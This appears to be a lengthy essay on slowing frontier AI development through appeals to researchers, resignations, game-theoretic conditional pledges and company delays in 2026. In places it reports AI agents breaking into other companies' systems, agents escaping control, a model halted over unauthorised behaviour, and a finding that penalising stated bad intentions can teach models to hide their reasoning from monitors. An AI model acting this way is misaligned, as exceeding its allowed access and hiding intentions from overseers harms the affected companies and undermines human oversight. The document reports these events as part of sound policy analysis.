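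Joliot-Curie's team reported in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and in April estimated how many. When a colleague of Szilard's cabled to propose a joint delay, Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work. Two days after the April paper, a pair of scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives. They might have written even without that paper, since German scientists had already published the discovery that uranium splits.

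Szilard had more success with Enrico Fermi, his colleague at Columbia University. In 1940 he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured graphite wrongly and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this set the German project back. Fermi gave up little by staying silent, because he could continue the research, and Szilard had an ally whom Fermi could not easily ignore.

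Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up the attempt, he left without anyone asking him to. The first test took place about seven months later, and there is no sign that his departure delayed it.

His example also could not persuade anyone at the time, because his colleagues did not know his real reason for leaving. American security officers had compiled a file falsely accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and he agreed to let colleagues believe he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. In a 1985 essay he described why others had stayed, and proof that the bomb was dangerous would not have addressed any of their reasons. Many were curious whether the bomb would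 work, some wanted to leave the moral question until after the test, and some feared for their careers.

He Jiankui went ahead with editing a gene in human embryos, which he intended to make the children resistant to HIV, despite objections from people he respected. Matthew Porteus, a gene-therapy researcher at Stanford, says he spent more than half an hour in early 2018 telling him why this was wrong. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy that April. According to the Associated Press, Mello objected by email, asked not to hear more about it and remained an adviser for months. The birth of twins became public in November.

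These scientists knew about a specific plan, had He's attention and spoke to him privately. But none of them is known to have alerted anyone who could stop him. He stopped only after the news broke and the Chinese authorities intervened. In 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

### What changes an AI researcher's mind

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to two large conferences. Gates presented the standard arguments about the risks of advanced AI and recorded their objections. About three quarters expected people to build very advanced AI eventually, but they were divided over whether controlling it would be a serious problem. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, about half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them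 to do something new at work.

These figures are encouraging for a single conversation, but they are self-reports from volunteers, with no comparison group. "Something new at work" could mean just reading a paper. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, so the views they recorded are now mainly of historical interest.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested written arguments on 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage. Each read one of four passages, which were a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-term scenario, an older essay on dangerous technologies, and an ordinary news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern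 rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

The test could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. People already interested in AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew it better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read about the subject, rather than the reverse. Explaining the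 concepts is therefore unlikely to change many minds by itself.

Many participants already wanted a slower pace. About 42% thought people should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon", and another 7% said never. The combined figure was lower in industry, at about 36%, though only 18 participants worked there. An appeal to such people does not first have to convince them that there is a problem.

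Neither Gates nor Field counted how many people changed jobs, and there seems to be no published study that follows AI researchers long enough to find out. The best evidence comes from individuals.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, changed their minds about its dangers late in their careers. Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Bengio had known the arguments for years but took them to heart only after ChatGPT appeared. He moved his own research towards safety and in 2025 founded a nonprofit, LawZero, for that work. By their own accounts, the abilities of new models did more to change their minds than any request. Hinton's departure did not visibly slow Google, which released its Gemini models seven months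 later.

Disbelief may no longer be the main obstacle to persuading staff at the leading companies to stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Both were still working there, and Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Someone who accepts that reasoning can agree with the warnings about AI and still see no point in leaving.

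### Resignations and the work left behind

Most of the researchers who have resigned in protest worked on safety. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had co-led a team that studied how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team, and four months after he left, it released o1, its first "reasoning" model. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, so the field did not lose his research.

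Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI resigned the same week. In July, Alex Turner announced that he had left Google DeepMind because of a contract with the Pentagon. Before leaving, he had gathered support from more than 250 colleagues for a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Google kept the contract. It says it opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that these commitments are not binding.

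David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the start of October. He said AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also said that OpenAI had continued to train and release the models it was warning about, and that work inside the company remained "frenetic" even as its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slower pace. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or withholds models when it needs to slow down. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) counts at least 14 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI paused some training that year because its agents had escaped control, not because it was short of staff.

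When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its ability to make models safe but very little of its ability to make them more capable. Unless the departure persuades others to act, the company may keep building at the same speed with less care.

Jacob Coxon's case is different because he worked on pretraining. He also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, since he would have received his first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The company went public that November. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would start to cut corners as the pressure grew.

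Coxon also urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Hubinger and Marks made their statements in reply to Coxon. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Coxon the "tipping point".

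That may give Coxon too much credit. Altman wrote that slowing down had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for several weeks, so the discussion began before Coxon's post. AI agents had also broken into real companies that summer, and employees of AI companies had already signed their petition for tools to buy time. Coxon probably made it easier for company leaders to say in public what they were already discussing in private.

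There is less evidence that Coxon slowed the work itself. The day after his first post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, and it gave no sign of stopping. Anthropic did postpone a pretraining run, the kind of work Coxon had done. But in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment and did not mention lost staff. If Coxon contributed to that decision, he did so by changing the climate of opinion in which Anthropic made it.

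### How to make the request

An appeal is easier to accept if it names one experiment. Pollack objected to putting a particular virus into a particular bacterium, and Mertz could go on studying the virus by other means. A researcher asked to "stop working on AI" would have to give up a whole career. A colleague could instead ask the person designing a company's next training run not to penalise the model for bad intentions in the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that this penalty can teach a model to hide such intentions. The researcher would give up little by agreeing, and both of them could check whether the penalty had been left out. However, a request this small would make one run safer without slowing development.

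Field reports that the researchers in Gates's interviews preferred technical material, written by machine-learning researchers for one another, to philosophical arguments. A former colleague who understands the training run is therefore likely to be more persuasive than a campaigner or a philosopher. Approaching people close to the recipient also helps, as when Mertz helped persuade Berg and Pegram helped persuade Fermi.

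A private conversation lets someone change their mind without losing face. Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers of some recombinant DNA experiments but never sent it, so Berg could reconsider without having to defend himself in print. He Jiankui's advisers also spoke to him in private, but he continued his work. Anyone who objects privately should decide beforehand whom to tell next, and when. At an AI company this might be the research lead, then the chief executive or a board member, and finally a regulator if the danger is serious enough. Turner took his objections to the leadership before he resigned, though without success.

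The timing of a request may matter as much as its wording. Hinton and Bengio reconsidered after seeing what new models could do, and the incidents of summer 2026 alarmed people who had heard the same warnings for years. A request that fails may be worth repeating after a surprising result or an accident.

Offering another job can also help, because it addresses the worry about careers that Rotblat described. An appeal that names a real vacancy is stronger than one that only recommends safety work. A transfer can also strengthen safety work far more than it weakens capabilities work. Suppose a company has 1,000 people making models more capable and 50 making them safe. If ten move to safety work, the first group shrinks by 1% and the second grows by 20%. The benefit depends on the ten being useful in their new jobs, and safety teams may not have enough experienced people to train them.

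Persuading only the most easily persuaded researchers to leave a company risks leaving fewer people there to object to a reckless decision. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about the dangers, and 100 of them leave. Under the square-root rule used earlier, the company's output falls by about 5%, but the worried share of its researchers falls from 20% to 11%. It may be better to ask a researcher with real influence over safety decisions to stay and refuse one dangerous step.

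### Gentle persuasion and open pressure

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a hostile approach backfires. Researchers accused of hastening the apocalypse will probably tell the accuser to go away, and they will be readier to dismiss the next person who raises the subject, even if that person has much better arguments. Byrnes therefore wants people to treat AI researchers as future allies and to start from what they already believe. He thinks one can be more direct with those who already accept that AI may be catastrophic.

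Supporters of open moral pressure answer that critics have already tried politeness for many years. If critics say a project might kill everyone but treat working on it as a respectable career, listeners may reasonably conclude that the critics do not mean it. Public disapproval can also make a job less attractive even when the pay is high, as it has for some people in the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. Gentle persuasion takes time, and there may be little left if AI is advancing as fast as its developers say.

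Nobody seems to have tested the two approaches against each other. Field's readings ranged in tone from a measured argument to an emotional scenario, but none accused the reader of anything. Berg's case offers a little support for both sides, since he reacted angrily to a blunt demand, as Byrnes would expect, but stopped the work within months.

Coxon's post shows that public criticism can achieve more than private doubts. But he had done the work himself and given up shares to leave. He accused two companies rather than named colleagues, and he acknowledged that Anthropic's staff understood the risks. The same words from a stranger might well have had the effect Byrnes fears.

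The better approach probably depends on what the recipient already believes. Someone who has never taken the risks seriously needs a patient conversation with a colleague. If someone already puts the chance of human extinction above 10%, it is fair to skip explaining the danger and ask why they still do the work and what would make them stop. Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

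Threats differ from moral pressure, and they have not been shown to work. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after it received information about a threat. *Wired* reported that the company linked the threat to a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI, which said it was committed to non-violence. Security staff advised employees to remove their badges and avoid clothing with the company's logo. There is no sign that any research slowed. Frightened employees are also less likely to agree to meet a stranger who wants to discuss their work, so a threat can prevent the private conversations most likely to change their minds.

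## Pledges that depend on others: staff and company heads

Some of the people who could slow AI development already accept that it is dangerous, but they keep working because they expect their rivals to carry on. Another warning will do little to stop them. They need a reason to believe that their rivals will stop too, or a pledge that binds them only if their rivals stop.

### When stopping pays

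Suppose two developers must each decide whether to stop or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

| | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It stops** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

The two developers do best if both stop. If only one stops, it loses its business and the other builds the dangerous system anyway. This is an assurance game, in which each side would rather stop if the other stops and keep going otherwise.

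Let p be the probability that the other developer stops. Stopping is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stopping is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to stop will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both stopped. If its rival reasons the same way, both race and get 2 each instead of 4.

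Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market for years. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from stopping, whatever the probability. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a developer that is certain its rival will stop does better by racing, so assurance about the rival doesn't give it a reason to stop.

Persuading a developer of the danger changes its payoffs. Suppose it comes to believe that a catastrophe is possible whoever builds the system, and takes 2 points off every outcome in which anyone races. Stopping alone is now worth −2, racing alone 1, and racing together 0, while stopping together is still worth 4. The developer should now stop if its rival is more than 40% likely to stop, down from 67%. If racing alone was originally worth 5, it is now worth 3, which is less than stopping together.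 This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in which the developer should stop if its rival is more than 67% likely to stop.

But fear alone can't bring the required probability down to zero. If the developer subtracts d points instead of 2, the threshold in the original game is 2/(3 + d), which shrinks as d grows but stays above zero. A developer that stops alone is still exposed to whatever its rival builds. So someone can put the chance of human extinction above 10% and still work at an AI company without being irrational or insincere.

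Assurance about rivals changes the probability that they will stop, but not the payoffs. If outside inspectors raise a developer's estimate of that probability, p, from 50% to 80%, the value of stopping rises from 2 to 3.2, while the value of racing rises only from 2.5 to 2.8. Stopping is now the better choice, even though the developer is no more worried about AI risk than before.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and stopping is worthwhile only if all four stop too. If they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to stop for there to be a 2/3 chance that all four do.

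### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

A conditional pledge removes the worst outcome, which is stopping alone. If both developers sign, both stop and each gets 4. If only one signs, the pledge does not take effect, so both race and each gets 2. Signing is therefore worth 2 + 2p, where p is now the chance that the other signs, and refusing is worth 2. Signing is the better choice even if the other has only a 10% chance of signing.

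The same holds in theory when racing alone is worth 5, because a developer that refuses to sign gets 2, not 5. However, once the pledge takes effect, each signatory could gain by secretly breaking it. A conditional pledge protects people from stopping alone, but it still needs outside checks if the temptation to cheat is strong.

A 2026 forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies this idea to individual staff. Each researcher would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier developer signed the same promise. The post leaves both numbers open. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. The suggested companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

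The organisers would begin with a survey asking whether staff would accept any version of the pledge. If so, they would open a secure website where people sign with their real names and prove where they work. The site would keep the names secret until the condition was met, but publish a running count for each company under a label such as "Org. A", so signatories could see when the walkout was getting close. They could withdraw if they changed jobs. The idea came from the example of the biologists who gave up mirror-image bacteria. The person who proposed it was not in a position to organise the pledge and offered the idea to anyone who was.

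The pledge's biggest weakness is that any one company can block it. If each of the seven has an 80% chance of reaching N signatures, and the chances are independent, all seven reach it only 21% of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises this to 33%. Leaving them out may be worthwhile, since their researchers could face government scrutiny and punishments worse than dismissal. But by Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a walkout without the Chinese companies would have to be short for the Americans to keep their lead.

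A pledge with a low N is easier to trigger but would have little effect. Under the square-root rule used earlier, if 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers stayed away for three months, its work would fall behind by less than five days. If 500 stayed away, it would lose nearly four weeks. Those figures assume that AI agents don't take over the absent researchers' work. The post acknowledges that researchers may not have this much influence for much longer.

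Signatories could also lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. According to figures in the post, about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere. Those on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. An organiser who had already set up a hardship fund and found employers willing to sponsor visas would have a better chance of collecting signatures than one with only a website.

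The post also does not solve the problem of secrecy. The site has to confirm that a person works at OpenAI without OpenAI finding out, and the author does not think any method of checking a work email address is free of risk. A leak would expose signers to retaliation before the pledge protected anyone. Even without a leak, a company that saw the count rising could train deputies or offer bonuses for staying.

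Some people might also sign because they expect the pledge never to take effect. The number of signatures would then overstate how many people would walk out, and the first few who stayed at work could persuade the rest to return.

Developers could also tie a pause to evidence of danger instead of a number of signatures. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, would have a company pause certain work whenever one of its models failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities. The other companies would be told of the failure and pause related work too, and all would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. But this gives each company a reason not to look too hard for failures, and in the fully voluntary version only public pressure would make rivals pause.

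### What staff have achieved together

No group of AI researchers has staged a walkout of this kind across several companies, but staff have acted together on narrower demands and sometimes won.

In 2018 Google was helping the US defence department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A few days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

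Google gave the employees what they asked for, but Maven continued. Other contractors took up the work, most prominently the data-analysis company Palantir, which won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it kept a Pentagon contract despite objections from Alex Turner and more than 250 colleagues. The 2018 campaign may have succeeded partly because Google had little to lose. Its managers told staff the Maven contract was worth only $9 million, although internal emails showed they hoped for far more later.

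The boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, was smaller and faster. In February 2018 KAIST opened a military AI research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it. They said they would end the boycott once KAIST's president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He did so almost at once, and they called off the boycott within days.

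The researchers had named one institution, one kind of work and the statement that would end the dispute. KAIST could easily agree, because its president said it had never planned to build such weapons. The centre stayed open and nobody inspected it afterwards, so the boycott produced a clear public promise but no evidence that any research stopped.

The most powerful joint action by AI staff was an attempt to reinstate a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

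The letter was a conditional threat, and it worked because almost all the staff signed it and everybody could see that they had. The signatories also had advantages that a walkout for safety would lack. They all worked for one company, Microsoft had promised them jobs, and many of them stood to make money from a share sale that depended on OpenAI's survival. A nearly unanimous staff can overrule a board, at least when doing so also serves their own interests, so a board that tried to halt AI development against its staff's wishes might be forced out within a week.

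In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that asked the US government for tools to slow AI development. It had more than 1,100 signatories at first, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, and later more than 1,200. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, their staff could sign it without risking their jobs, which helps explain why so many did. It also means that a signature is weak evidence that an employee would walk out. But the letter did spread an idea. Amodei linked to it in his September essay and used its name for his own plan.

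### Anthropic and the US defence department

A dispute early in 2026 tested whether a company would stick to a refusal when a rival was ready to replace it. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose models the department was already using, wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

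In a statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He was also concerned that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, legally purchased records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said that officials had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to compel it to cooperate, and that these threats were contradictory because the first implied the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

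The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the uses than about who should make the final decision on them.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court over the designation. Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026) reported in June that the dispute was easing in parts of the government.

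OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said the deal included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics replied that the limits relied heavily on existing law. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had meanwhile signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse the uses Anthropic had refused. They argued that the department was counting on each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew the others' positions.

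That is the problem of the assurance game, and the letter came too late to solve it. A written promise between the companies might have done more if they had made it before the department set its deadline. The episode shows that a chief executive will sometimes refuse a powerful customer without knowing what rivals will do, even when refusing does the company real harm. But it concerned only two uses of existing models, and Anthropic kept developing new ones throughout.

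### From an open letter to "I think so"

The March 2023 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers. It asked governments to impose one if companies would not. But the letter had no section where a chief executive could pledge to stop if specific other companies did. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

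Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". In his view, nobody would have known how to use the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of the letter could reply that six months would still have helped governments, which needed time to write laws.

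In September 2025 two men went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and called on the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi made a more modest demand outside Google DeepMind in London, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

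In the game above, Reichstadter was asking Anthropic to accept the outcome worth 0. Trazzi was asking Hassabis for a promise that would require nothing of him unless everyone else joined, and might make others a little more willing to join. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind halted its work.

Four months later, at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said something close to what Trazzi wanted. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other big AI company in the world was willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the exchange. There is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted his answer. He presented it as a long-held wish for scientists to work together on the last steps to human-level AI, in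 something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva.

The answer committed him to very little. He said he would probably speak in favour of a pause, not that DeepMind would stop. He did not say which companies had to join, which work would stop, for how long, or who would check compliance. He also added the condition that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. And DeepMind belongs to Google, whose leaders could overrule him.

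The journalist Robert Wright, whom the blog post quotes, called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. That is true of nearly any conditional promise when it is first made. The answer would be worth more if somebody followed it up. A rival chief executive could send him a list of companies, a definition of the work and a proposed inspector, and ask whether he would sign. If he refused, the public would at least learn which part he objected to.

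In June 2026 Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers at the frontier to take part, with rules on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it (CNA, *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*). It did not promise to join such a pause on stated terms. In February it had dropped a pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI even if rivals were close to matching it. Tech Trenches dismissed the June position as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

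### The delays of 2026

The companies that delayed work in 2026 all did so without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Meta spent several extra months on its Muse agent. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and later that month it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

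In mid-September Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges and the right to publish. It would not yet promise to slow down by itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic is doing but does not slow the company down. Such checks still matter in an assurance game because they help rivals estimate p. Altman said OpenAI would take a similar step. Mowshowitz complains that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

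By 30 November Anthropic had gone further and postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic was building new computing systems to make the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, harder to steal, and had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It was still selling improved models, however. Tech Trenches notes that updated versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November.

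Stopping alone is worth 0 to a company, but it might still accept a six-week pause alone, probably because it would lose only a few weeks of a lead that may last months and would get better security in return. If pausing briefly while a rival races is worth 2.5, more than the 2 from racing alongside the rival, the company will pause whatever it expects the others to do. A halt of a year or more would let a rival overtake it, so companies would need assurance that their rivals will stop too, and no company has offered to halt for that long.

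In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The first objection is mostly about how likely others are to stop, and better verification could change that. The second is about how good the outcomes would be. If he would refuse even a pause that China had joined, he prefers some other outcome to everyone stopping, and no assurance about rivals would persuade him. Anyone appealing to him should first ask which objection he means.

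A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published OpenAI's own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be relaxed as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

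Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures even though rivals could learn from them. This is meant to reassure other companies, since a company that can see its rivals' progress has less need to assume the worst. But the measure is not ready to support a pledge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures, according to Diario TI. Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

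Together, the two essays contain most of the parts of a conditional pledge. Amodei offers inspectors and a delay, and OpenAI offers a measure and a set of thresholds. But neither company wrote down what it would do if the other agreed. Amodei wants Congress to settle the matter by law, partly because competition law makes some agreements between companies risky.

### Zuckerberg and Huang

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the idea that careful companies need to wait for one another. He wrote in September that every developer has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace. He said of Meta's delay to Muse, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

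Zuckerberg gives two reasons why caution is in a company's own interest, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*: customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. If he is right, AI companies are not in an assurance game, because each does best by being careful whatever its rivals do.

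Zuckerberg's argument works well for faults that customers notice, but much less well for a catastrophe. Meta's delay is an example of the first, and Anthropic's may be another. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost many times its value. Customers also cannot see how a company uses an unreleased model in its own research. In August, Meta disclosed that Muse had broken into another company's systems during a security test, which the incentives Zuckerberg relies on did not prevent.

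Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes any slowdown. He told CBS News that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. In August he had said that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

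Nvidia sells the chips on which most developers train their models, so it has more to lose from a joint pause than from a pause by one company. Anthropic's rivals would keep buying chips if it stopped alone, but orders would slow if all the developers slowed down. Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026) makes this point and reports that Nvidia's shares fell by about 3.4% on a day when investors were weighing the calls for a slowdown. A promise that all the developers will stop might reassure Altman, but it would make Huang more opposed. Huang can't halt a training run himself, but the president listens to him, so organisers of a joint pledge should expect him to lobby against it.

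### Why the companies slowed down

The companies' leaders had heard the case for slowing down for years before they acted on it. The open letter of 2023 and the hunger strikes of 2025 led to no known delay. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their models. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training and Amodei had called for a slower pace.

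This order of events suggests that incidents mattered more than appeals. Amodei says as much, giving two reasons for changing his mind: the Hugging Face attack and the growing speed at which AI helps build better AI. He thinks every company should act as if the attack had been its own. His later statement that no incident prompted the pretraining delay is compatible with this, because it means only that Anthropic was not responding to a breach of its own.

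Incidents cannot be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic held back Mythos months before the Hugging Face attack because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Meta had an incident too, and Zuckerberg still opposes a coordinated slowdown. After a break-in, a chief executive can fix one security hole or delay the next model, and people who had spent years listening to arguments about losing control of AI were more likely to choose the delay. The staff letter probably also helped by giving leaders a word for slowing down that did not mean stopping.

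Self-interest also explains part of the delay. Anthropic's weights are among its most valuable possessions, so it would have had reason to protect them from thieves even if it did not care about safety. The company mentioned the delay in its listing document in October and went public on 19 November. Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings so often appear close to a product launch or a financial event. Politics may have played a part too. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely. A company that has already slowed down is in a better position to influence what those laws require.

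On the other hand, Anthropic's October disclosure appeared among the risks to investors, where a company is unlikely to advertise. Anthropic warned there that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These are the companies' own accounts, but a company would not need to warn investors about a delay that did it no harm.

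Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day the delay made headlines, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares had fallen the week before and index funds had to buy them that day as the company was joining a set of global stock indexes. Still, Anthropic's shareholders tolerated a six-week delay, and a chief executive who says that shareholders never would has to explain why they did.

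All these delays were short, probably because fear of the next incident was enough to justify weeks or months of work on security, but not letting a rival take the lead. For a longer halt, somebody has to assure companies that their rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI had no such assurance when it paused in September.

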